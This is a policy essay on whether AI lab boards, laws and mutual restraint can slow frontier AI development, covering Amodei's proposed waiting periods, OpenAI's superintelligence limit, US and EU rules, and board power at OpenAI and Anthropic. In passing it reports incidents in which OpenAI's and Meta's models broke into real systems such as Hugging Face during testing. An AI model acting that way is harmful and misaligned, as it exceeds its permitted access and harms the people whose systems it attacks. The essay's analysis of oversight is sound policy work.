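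Unlike the stag hunt, this doesn't require competitors to fear a catastrophe, only to want the same engineers, so it is a more promising way to reach a lab whose owner thinks the dangers are exaggerated. But recruits have to care about the practice, and an engineer who wants to work on the most capable models may not choose an employer for its delays.

Amodei admits that the lead that strengthens this influence also speeds up the field. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the influence isn't worth the acceleration because the practices Anthropic wants others to copy are "woefully inadequate". He likes the recruiting mechanism and expects its effects to be good in most cases. But he worries that candidates will praise a practice just to get hired at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much it matters to recruits.

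The history of safety frameworks is the best evidence that practices spread. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its own in 2023, and that some companies later added comparable filters against biological weapons. By early 2026, 11 other companies had such a framework, according to Williams and Freund, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU had drawn on these frameworks.

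It is less clear whether Anthropic's example led other labs to adopt similar policies. Dubach notes in *Two Anthropics* that pressure from regulators on all the labs could also explain the similarity. The first competitors adopted their policies before the law required them to, which suggests that Anthropic had some effect, but they may have been preparing for rules they expected.

The July incidents are a quicker example. OpenAI disclosed its breach on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began its own review, citing OpenAI's disclosure, and then urged other labs to do the same. Meta also reported that its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. Other labs learned from what OpenAI disclosed, even though OpenAI wasn't setting an example by choice, since Hugging Face had already made the attack public.

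Most of these practices burden a lab much less than a long delay would. A lab can publish a policy, filter some requests or review old test records without losing its place in the race. Anthropic's current policy reflects this difference. The company promises a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguards, but only if it can do so at a comparable cost. Labs can also follow each other in weakening commitments. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will treat the end of Anthropic's pledge to pause as an excuse to weaken their own.

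### Followers who learn from the leader

A leader's restraint can also slow competitors who don't want to show restraint themselves, because some labs improve their models through distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The software developer Simon Willison notes that Anthropic has called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations". In its paper on competition with China, Anthropic lists curbs on distillation alongside export controls as a way to secure the democracies' lead. The company evidently thinks its competitors gain a lot from copying, though it also has a commercial reason to object.

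In an extreme case, a follower can only copy the leader and needs 10 weeks to match each new model. If the leader holds back a release for 6 weeks, the follower also matches it 6 weeks later, and the leader is still 10 weeks ahead. The leader could delay every release this way without using up its lead. It would lose sales during each delay, but not to a better model.

No major competitor is likely to depend that heavily on copying another lab's models. If Anthropic lost much of its lead by holding back Mythos, as Amodei believes, at least one competitor must have kept advancing without being able to copy it. Holding back a model probably slows labs some way behind the frontier more than those close enough to take the lead.

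The effect of restraint also depends on what the leader delays. Holding back a release immediately leaves followers with less to copy, while delaying pretraining does so only once the next model would have come out. Theft is a separate danger, because someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can catch up almost at once. Anthropic told investors that it had delayed pretraining to protect its weights better. If that security work prevents a theft, it slows a follower without the follower's cooperation.

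### Which arguments depend on competitors

Preventing accidents inside a lab lowers risk whatever its competitors do, although it can't remove the risk those competitors create. A lab doesn't need to be ahead to prevent its own accidents, so this applies as much to the fifth-best lab as to the best.

A lab can use its lead to slow down only while it is ahead, so the benefit ends when a competitor catches up. Giving competitors less to copy also slows them only if the lab is ahead, since they have little to learn from a lab that is behind them.

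The stag hunt and the race to the top both depend on other labs following. In the stag hunt, competitors must fear a catastrophe enough to prefer a joint slowdown, while in the race to the top they must see some advantage in hiring, sales or reputation. The lab that slows down first doesn't strictly need to be ahead in either case, but a lab far behind the frontier would have little influence, because its slowdown wouldn't make the others feel much safer and fewer of them would be competing with it for staff.

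## The case that only rules binding every lab can slow the race

A board that slows its own lab can only hope that competitors will do the same, while a law could require them to. On this view, directors can do little about the industry's pace until governments act.

Some labs agree, at least in principle. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its blueprint for a US federal law, OpenAI wrote that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that labs can't deal with the risks alone and need common safety standards, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control, calls for slowdowns*. Amodei thinks self-regulation isn't enough because a single company that ignored it could endanger the public. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes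 para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants compulsory rules like those for aircraft and medicines.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, racing was worth one point more to a lab than slowing down, whatever its competitor did. If the points measure how much each outcome is worth, a law would make slowing down the better choice by imposing an expected penalty of more than one point. The expected penalty is the size of the punishment multiplied by the chance that a regulator catches the lab, so even a severe punishment has little effect if nobody can check compliance.

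OpenAI's blueprint doesn't include a penalty for going too fast. Labs would have to submit the most capable models for evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, before releasing them publicly. CAISI could recommend changes, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". If it missed a legal deadline, the lab could release the model anyway. Each lab would therefore still set its own pace, which is hard to reconcile with the principle that no lab should. OpenAI does present this as an early stage, in which CAISI builds expertise and gradually takes on new duties. Labs would have to publish the findings and their response, and outside assessors would regularly measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. A government that wanted to limit the pace later would need that information.

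### Amodei's five principles

Amodei had asked for more than this in June 2026. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared frontier models to aircraft and argued that the government should be able to block the release of unsafe ones. On 30 November he extended the idea to training and to use inside the lab, where a good deal of the risk arises. His outline for a federal law has five parts:

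1. Labs would assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it and when they start using it internally, not only when they release it. They would also disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or private organisations that they license, would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. The government could block release, training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable, subject to "a defined administrative process", in the summary by Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026).
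3. Every frontier lab would admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with employee-like access who check its safety practices from within.
4. Labs would have to wait before using a much more capable model to build its successor.
5. An agency could stop labs from training or deploying models whose capabilities had outrun their safeguards.

The law would not apply to smaller companies. Anthropic's legislative framework from June is one example of where the cutoff might be. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and either have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic suggests reviewing those criteria at least once a year and eventually basing them on capability, since dangerous models will probably need less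 computing power over time.

Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and let states be stricter in most areas. OpenAI's blueprint would override state laws on the same frontier risks. Anthropic's lobbying has been less clear on this point. In October 2026, a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress leaked, and one of the company's top lobbyists promised to revise it, including how it dealt with state laws (UA.News, citing Semafor).

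Some politicians consider the five principles far too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, says he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026)). Amodei rejects a ban or a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

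### How the waiting period would work

The waiting period starts when a lab finishes training a model much more capable than earlier ones. For the first 60 to 90 days, the lab can't use that model to write code, run experiments or generate data for the next frontier model. It can use the model for narrowly defined safety work, and human researchers can study how the model behaves. A qualified agency can extend the wait. Once the wait ends, the model can help build its successor, which has its own waiting period. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own.

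Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away. To assess the comparison, suppose for illustration that the first successor takes 120 days to build, that each new model halves the time it takes to build the next, and that labs do no work on a successor during the wait. The table gives the day each successor is ready, counted from the end of the first model's training.

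| Successor | No wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 120 | 180 | 210 |
| Second | 180 | 300 | 360 |
| Third | 210 | 390 | 480 |
| Fourth | 225 | 465 | 585 |
| Fifth | 233 | 533 | 683 |

A 90-day wait keeps successors more than 90 days apart, however fast the models become at research, whereas without it the fifth successor arrives about a week after the fourth. The rule therefore has little effect while people still do most of the work and a model takes many months to build, but a large effect once AI shortens that time to weeks. The figures overstate the effect, since a real lab would keep working with its older models during the wait.

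A 90-day wait could already matter at the current pace of releases. Anthropic released two models seven weeks apart in autumn 2026. If both had counted as much more capable, the lab could not have used the first for capabilities research until well after the second was out.

This rule avoids the main problem with a pause by one lab. If the leader finishes a model 10 weeks before its nearest competitor, its waiting period also ends 10 weeks earlier, so it keeps its lead. But this depends on how the law defines "much more capable". If the law compares each model with the same lab's previous one, every lab has to wait. If it compares each model with the best that any lab has built, the leader has to wait while a competitor that merely matches it can carry on.

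### Blocking models whose safeguards lag

Amodei's fifth principle could be a limit on the computing power that labs use for new capabilities, but he prefers capability thresholds. An agency such as CAISI would set a capability level and the safeguards that a model at that level needs. If a lab's model reached that level without those safeguards, the lab couldn't continue training the model or deploy it until the safeguards were in place. Diario TI notes that he doesn't propose specific values.

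A limit on computing power slows careful and careless labs equally. A capability threshold lets a lab go faster if it improves its safety work, so labs compete partly on safety. That advantage depends on tests that can tell whether a model has reached the threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic has found that tests often can't settle the first question. A regulator would have the same difficulty, and a lab's lawyers would be arguing against it. Blocking training is harder still, because nobody knows exactly what a model can do until the lab has trained it. The regulator would have to rely on forecasts or on tests partway through training.

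All this gives officials a lot of discretion. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure. He objects that Amodei doesn't explain who would oversee the officials, and that when regulated labs have large legal teams, the incumbents write the rules and shut others out. Hot Air adds that the outside auditors could be people whom Anthropic or its associates had funded.

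Economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulators slowly and behind closed doors, whereas the argument about AI is taking place in public, UA.News reports. The exemption for smaller companies also answers part of the charge, since a start-up below the thresholds would have no new duties, but it doesn't help a challenger that has just grown past them. Whatever its motives, a leading lab should want a wait that lets every lab keep its place. Any rule that slows everyone equally preserves their order, so this advantage is a reason to keep the labs from choosing their own auditors rather than a reason to reject the rule. Amodei also wants protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, since a government with this power could use it against a company it disliked.

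### Labs outside the law

A US law would bind every American lab but no Chinese ones, so the US would face the same problem with China that a lab slowing down alone faces with its competitors. Amodei puts the American lead at six to twelve months at most, so one 90-day wait equals a quarter to half of that lead. The actual loss would be smaller, because American labs would keep working during the wait, but it could add up over several models.

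His answer is to combine domestic rules with measures to slow China down: export controls on chips and limits on its remote access to data centres. thezvi agrees that the US has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. This seems plausible for a delay of a few months, but it is less convincing for a longer one, which would need either very effective export controls or an agreement with China. Altman and Pachocki have called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*.

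### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, within hours of Amodei's essay. It suggests two principles for shared standards. The first is that there should be limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence becomes, and that these limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second is that labs should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the main test would be whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

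They would measure capability mainly by perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. It is the inverse of the average probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model gives to the correct next piece of text. A model that gives the correct piece a one in ten chance each time has a perplexity of 10. If that chance rises to one in five, perplexity falls to 5.

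OpenAI has begun publishing its own progress on this measure, but Pachocki concedes that labs calculate it in different ways. For instance, a model that reads text in shorter pieces will usually score better because each piece is easier to guess. Perplexity on ordinary text also may not reflect the many skills that labs teach models after pretraining. A law would need one test that every lab ran the same way.

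The thresholds closely resemble Amodei's fifth principle. The overall limit goes further than anything in his outline, because it would apply even to a perfectly aligned model. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. Amodei would allow a model once its safeguards were good enough. He would also restrict how fast one model could help build the next, and OpenAI has no equivalent.

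The larger difference is enforcement. Amodei asks Congress for an agency that can block a model. UA.News points out that OpenAI explains neither what governments would do nor what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Altman himself calls the limit "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)). Yet he and Brockman explain clearly why shared rules are necessary. They write that OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, and that its pause in September came at "a real competitive cost". An unenforced standard wouldn't remove that cost.

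### The rules that exist now

No law in force in the US or the EU limits how fast companies can develop AI. The EU AI Act comes closest to letting a regulator stop a model. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, including American and Chinese ones. The European Commission can demand changes, and can restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission can't stop a lab from training a model in California, or from using it there to build the next one.

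California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. It doesn't let the state block a model, and its maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX more than that every hour for computing power, so the fine alone wouldn't change a lab's plans. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

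New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois passed SB 315 in early 2026. Amodei calls both, along with SB 53, transparency legislation, and OpenAI says all three have the same core requirements.

| Rule | Does it limit pace? | Whom it binds | What it asks of boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Only indirectly, through access to the EU market | Developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU, with more duties for the most capable models | Nothing directly; a voluntary code of practice asks companies to assign oversight of serious risks |
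| California SB 53 | No | Frontier developers, with more duties for those with over $500 million in revenue | Directors receive employees' safety reports, and the company's responses, every quarter |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Large frontier developers | The general duty to see that the company complies |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Frontier developers | The general duty to see that the company complies |
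| White House Accord | No | Nobody legally; six companies signed it | An independent committee to oversee safety controls and audits |

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, covers boards in the most detail and has the least legal force. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it with President Trump. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended but didn't sign. Each company promises internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and "an independent committee of the board of directors" that receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

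Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't create a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. OpenAI and Anthropic already had safety committees, so the clause on boards should change more at the other companies. At xAI and Meta, though, a controlling owner can replace the directors the committee depends on. A company could also comply fully with the accord while developing AI as fast as it liked.

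Trump's AI accord seems to have been intended to let labs regulate themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump called the accord "morally binding" and vowed on the same day not to "stifle" AI. An order he signed in June set up government reviews of frontier models before release, but these are also voluntary, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Amodei signed the accord and told reporters it was only "a start". The text leaves open the possibility of making its steps law later.

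A binding federal law is more likely under the Democratic-majority Congress that takes office in January 2027, but Trump could veto it (Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*). Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him. States can pass laws without his approval, but so far they have chosen transparency rules rather than limits.

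Even willing legislators take a long time. New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, about a year and a half before it takes effect. A lab that releases a model every seven weeks would release about 11 in that time. Amodei wrote in June that Congress can need several years to act, and that early policies were already at least a year behind the technology. Letting an agency adjust thresholds and waiting periods would help, since Congress would have to act only once, but it would also give more power to the officials whom critics of the plan distrust.

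### What boards add

So boards will probably have to work without binding limits on pace for some time. They can still prevent accidents in their own labs and use a lead over competitors for safety work. They also decide which laws their company supports, which is one way they can affect competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about whether an agency should be able to block a model and whether states should be free to go further. Anthropic has promised "substantial financial backing" for its proposals. A public-interest director who can't slow down Meta could at least ask whether their own company's lobbyists are working for the rules its chief executive recommends in public.

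Once binding rules exist, a regulator can hold every lab to the same minimum, which no board can do. It would still depend heavily on what the labs tell it. Before the Hugging Face break-in, even OpenAI's leaders didn't know how significant the early warnings were, and a regulator that relied on their reports would have known even less. Directors can question staff, order an internal investigation and insist that managers pass on bad news. SB 53 already helps them by requiring that safety concerns employees raise anonymously reach the directors every quarter. An embedded evaluator might find the same problems, but only the board can dismiss a chief executive who hid them.

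OpenAI's board already answers for terms set by public officials. When the company restructured in 2025, state attorneys general secured commitments about safety and security decisions. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) argues that these commitments cover the kinds of decisions that led to the Hugging Face break-in, such as how to supervise an untested model and when to restart it. It concludes that OpenAI's nonprofit must answer for those decisions. The commitments bind only OpenAI, but a law could require the same of every lab's board.

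Directors can also act where the law leaves a gap. They can hold back a model that is just below a legal capability threshold but nearly as dangerous as one just above it. If, on day 85 of a 90-day wait, a lab finds behaviour it can't explain, its board can extend the wait without asking an agency. Competitors can take advantage when one lab does more than the law requires, but the law limits how much they gain. A leader that is 10 weeks ahead and waits three weeks longer than it has to is still seven weeks ahead, and its competitor still has to complete a waiting period.

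A lab could also obey a rule while defeating its purpose. It could label capabilities research as safety work to get around the waiting period, or split one large improvement into several small ones so that no single model counted as much more capable than the last. Outsiders would struggle to prove either. Tech Trenches makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's voluntary 14-day rule. Directors can ask managers to justify these decisions, and can stop rewarding managers for speed alone.

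They are less likely to do this at a lab whose controlling owner wants to go faster, so a regulator would have to inspect such a lab more closely. At any lab, directors might also treat the legal minimum as all that safety requires. Amodei's outline would partly remedy this by keeping a company that failed to take reasonable care liable for the harm it caused, even if it had complied with every AI rule. Its shareholders would then have a financial reason to want a careful board.

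## Whether boards have been able to hold back their own labs

The arguments so far assume that a lab's directors can impose restraint, which competitors might then undo. Directors do have the legal authority, but in the best-known case of a frontier lab's board using its strongest power, the board lost within five days.

### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members. Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked for the company, while Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner did not. The directors had no duty to increase shareholders' profits, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explains. The bylaws let a majority remove any director in writing, without warning or a formal meeting, so Sutskever and the three outsiders had the formal power to remove Altman from the board.

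On Friday 17 November, the directors dismissed Altman on a video call, with five to ten minutes' warning. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, also had little notice. The directors announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman and Jakub Pachocki, who is now chief scientist, resigned the same day.

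On Saturday, as investors pressed for Altman's return, the directors agreed in principle to resign and reinstate him, but missed the deadline to do so.

Altman came to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. Murati wanted to rehire him. The directors instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. A possible deal to merge OpenAI with Anthropic failed because Amodei refused to negotiate.

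On Monday, Microsoft hired Altman, Brockman and several colleagues for a new AI research team. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. Counts of the signatures range from nearly 670 of about 700 employees to 745 of 770. Sutskever also signed, and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal.

The two sides reached a deal on Tuesday, and Altman was chief executive again by Wednesday 22 November. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former head of the software company Salesforce, and the economist Lawrence Summers joined him. Altman and Brockman gave up their seats, and Altman accepted an investigation by a law firm. In March 2024 the firm found that his behaviour "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board, which also added three new directors.

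### How a job offer beat a legal power

No court or shareholder overruled the directors. They could have kept Shear and refused to resign, but they would have controlled a company with almost no staff.

Microsoft's offer made the threat believable. An employee who resigns alone gives up a job and possibly some valuable shares, and OpenAI was planning a share sale that valued the company at $86 billion. But if nearly everyone leaves for the same employer at once, those who stay have shares in a company with almost no staff. Microsoft had the money and computing power to take in the whole lab and had already hired its leaders.

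If OpenAI's directors had held out, the research would probably have continued at Microsoft, whose board had no duty to OpenAI's mission. A competitor usually needs months to catch up with a lab that holds back, but Microsoft could have done so within weeks because it would have hired OpenAI's own staff.

TIME attributes Altman's return to pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees who held valuable equity. All of them stood to lose money if OpenAI collapsed, so the staff could have wanted him back even if they agreed with the directors about safety.

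Another explanation is that the directors lost because they never made their case. They gave the staff one vague phrase about candour, although they had much more evidence. *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports Sutskever's 2026 testimony that he had spent months gathering evidence. Toner said in May 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the board and misdescribed the company's safety processes, but Altman had already been back for six months.

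Murati's testimony supports this explanation. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she said that Altman told different people opposite things and was sometimes deceptive. Yet she wanted him to stay, pressed the directors for a fuller justification, and feared that the company would "completely" blow up. If the directors couldn't win over a senior manager who shared some of their complaints, they had little chance of persuading hundreds of employees who knew less.

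Murati's testimony also suggests that a better explanation might not have been enough. She knew about Altman's conduct firsthand and still didn't want him to go. More detail might have divided the staff without turning most of them against him. But even a divided staff would have helped the directors, because Microsoft could then have hired only part of the lab.

Both explanations are probably right. The directors' silence helped unite the staff, and Microsoft offered them jobs. A board can deal with the first problem by preparing evidence it can share before it acts, but it can't stop another company from hiring its staff.

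The OpenAI crisis is only indirect evidence about whether a board can slow its own lab, because the directors said they removed Altman over a lack of candour, not the pace of development. Employees would have less reason to leave over a short delay to a model, since they would keep their leader and their shares would lose little value.

Directors can't use their powers to delay a release they don't know about, which makes the release of ChatGPT a year earlier a more relevant case. Khaleej Times reports that Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication".

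### What OpenAI's committee can stop

OpenAI has since given some of its directors a way to delay a model's release without dismissing anyone. The Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI announced in May 2024, reviews major models and can hold back a release until OpenAI has resolved its safety concerns, according to OpenAI (2025).

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, two state attorneys general made this power harder to remove. California's signed an agreement with the company, and Delaware's issued a Statement of No Objection on similar terms. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) covers both the committee and the board of the for-profit company:

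- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The committee belongs to the nonprofit and has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security.
- It can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
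- Its chair, currently Zico Kolter, can't be a director of the for-profit company, but he can attend all of its board and committee meetings.

Kolter also receives the information that the company's directors regularly get, and anything else they get about AI safety. That partly addresses what went wrong with ChatGPT, but it doesn't help if managers keep something from the directors too.

Even directors who strictly follow the duty to consider only the mission can take competition into account. They may not oppose a delay because it would cost shareholders money, but they could oppose it on the displacement argument that a less careful lab might take the lead and harm humanity.

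The agreement doesn't let California's attorney general halt a model. The office must receive advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, and a San Francisco court would settle any dispute. The nonprofit must also give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control. These terms protect the committee's power but leave the directors to decide whether to use it.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that the authority to stop a system is "a claim, not a fact" until somebody has used or tested it. Under its test, a lab should be able to name the person who decides, give the date when the arrangement began, and publish a number that outsiders can measure. The lab should also have used the stop or tested it in front of independent observers, or admit that it has done neither.

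OpenAI's committee has had some success in holding back the lab's models. Kolter testified under oath in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested two delays, and that its questions and requests for data had delayed other models many times. According to Not For Private Gain, he also said that nobody had pushed back.

But the group notes that the public doesn't know when or why the committee used this power. The two delays were also a fairly easy test, because nobody pushed back. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish stopping a model from requesting a delay, and ask whether a stop would hold if competitors continued. When a chief executive readily agrees to a request, nobody learns what would happen if he refused while a rival was about to release something better.

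The delays that followed from the committee's questions may be better evidence than the two formal requests. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn against scoring a lab by its number of stops, because a lab that takes challenges seriously may seldom need one. They think the number of decisions that changed after somebody objected is more informative. Kolter's "many other times" suggests that this number is above zero at OpenAI, but nobody outside the company can check unless OpenAI publishes it.

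The committee also needs enough staff to know when to object. All its members are part-time directors, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone worked full-time to help them oversee the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". It also wasn't public whether managers had told the committee about the earlier security failures before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

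The two boards overlap almost completely, which makes the nonprofit less independent. At the time of the group's review, Kolter was the only director who served only on the nonprofit's board. The others would be checking a company they also helped to run. Two directors who joined both boards in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, head companies that are significant customers of OpenAI.

Both attorneys general had asked for more separation. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), at least two directors, including Kolter, had to be serving only on the nonprofit's board within a year. The deadline was late October 2026, and OpenAI had not named the second director by September.

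Paul Christiano's appointment that month didn't fill the gap, because he joined both boards. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reports that he did join the Safety and Security Committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and advised the US government's AI testing body.

Christiano can probably judge a safety argument better than most directors can. This matters because a committee that can't assess the evidence has to rely on managers to interpret it. He would still depend on managers to supply the evidence, and one expert can't do the work of a permanent staff.

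### What Anthropic's trust can stop

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can replace a majority of the directors but can't halt a model itself, and replacing directors is a slow way to stop a release that is a few days away.

The trust used its power of appointment in May 2025, when it put Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings on Anthropic's board. Buddy Shah, who chairs the trust, cited his leadership experience, his philanthropy and his commitment to dealing with AI's effects on society, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix’s Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025). Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, called him an ideal addition.

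An appointment that managers welcome doesn't show whether trustees could replace a director over managers' objections. Hastings also wasn't an expert on AI safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, his commentary on the October prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the trust still looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

He also reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic has created a separate class of stock for employees that has no financial value and carries votes on only a few matters. This is consistent with his reading, although he and the news reports describe different aspects of the same document.

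If Mowshowitz is right, leaders and staff like those who defeated OpenAI's board in 2023 could defeat the trust by vote, without threatening to leave. The founders include the chief executive and the president, who would be most likely to oppose a delay they hadn't chosen. The trust's power is therefore most secure when the founders disagree with each other, or when enough employees side with the trustees.

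TIME reports that after Altman's return, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there, and he told them it couldn't. They were presumably worried that a board might suddenly dismiss the chief executive. Someone who wants directors to be able to slow a lab down would worry more that OpenAI's board had to take Altman back.

The prospectus describes a board on which managers have a good deal of influence. Daniela Amodei, a manager and the chief executive's sister, chairs it, according to Financial Express. She also sits on the nominations and governance committee. Nasdaq would normally require that committee to be independent, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls most of the board seats, according to Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?*.

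Reuters also reports that once most founders have left and their special share is gone, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year. It adds that if the trust's stock passes to somebody who doesn't share Anthropic's mission, the company's rules on its public benefit purpose will still bind the directors. These terms could protect a cautious board after the founders have gone, but they wouldn't make a board cautious.

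Unlike OpenAI's directors, Anthropic's must consider shareholders' returns even when deciding questions of safety. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission, according to NDTV Profit. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that an earlier draft contained a similar warning about decisions that may conflict with the company's "short, medium or long-term financial interests". Directors who order a delay can point out that they warned investors, but the warnings don't require them to order one.

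### Who decided the pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models or training in 2026. These pauses are evidence of board power only if directors ordered them, or at least could have ordered them against the managers' wishes. The table also includes the two delays Kolter testified about, which may have happened before 2026.

| Pause or delay | What the company or its leaders have said | Directors' part |
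|---|---|---|
| Two OpenAI models, before May 2026 | Kolter testified about both | **They requested both delays** |
| Anthropic's Mythos, February to June | Amodei described it as Anthropic's choice | Unconfirmed |
| OpenAI's slowdown in training, August | OpenAI announced it as a company decision | Unconfirmed |
| OpenAI's training pause, September | Altman and Brockman described it as OpenAI's | Unconfirmed |
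| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, September | OpenAI said it had chosen not to release it | Unconfirmed |
| Anthropic's delay to pretraining, announced in November | Anthropic announced it as a company decision | They must have known by October; whether they ordered it is unconfirmed |

A statement that "OpenAI" or "Anthropic" decided something could refer to the managers, the directors or both. OpenAI's usual procedure suggests that managers act first. According to OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, while the Safety and Security Committee oversees major releases. The committee could have stepped in at any point.

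The committee had the power to block GPT-6.1 Astra, because the agreement with California allows it to hold back a finished model for safety reasons. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

The committee's authority over training is less clear. It oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models, and its approval right covers the company's actions on safety and security. But under the California Attorney General's agreement, the furthest the committee can go is to halt a release, and the agreement doesn't mention halting a training run. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has never publicly explained what it counts as a safety and security decision. If OpenAI interprets the term narrowly, managers might have been the only people who could order the August and September pauses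 without a full board vote.

Slightly more is known about Anthropic's delay to pretraining, because the company had disclosed a delay to investors in October. US securities law requires a majority of directors to sign the registration statement that contains a prospectus, so Anthropic's directors had to take legal responsibility for that disclosure weeks before the public announcement. They may have ordered the delay, approved the managers' proposal, or just been told about it.

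Amodei and Altman both publicly defended their companies' decisions to hold back, so these don't look like cases in which a board overruled its chief executive. If everyone agreed, who decided hardly matters for this pause, but it matters for the next one. Managers who choose to pause can also choose to resume, and the question for a public-interest director is whether the board could then insist on holding back.

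A board could partly test its ability to hold back its lab without waiting for a crisis, since Rosenbacke and colleagues accept a test in front of independent observers in place of a real stop. It could order an unannounced halt to one training run, let an embedded evaluator watch, and measure how long the staff take to comply. The lab would lose a few hours of computing time. The test would show whether the board's order reaches the people running the model and whether they obey it, but not whether they would stay through a six-month delay if a competitor offered to hire them all.

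## What competitors did when a lab held back

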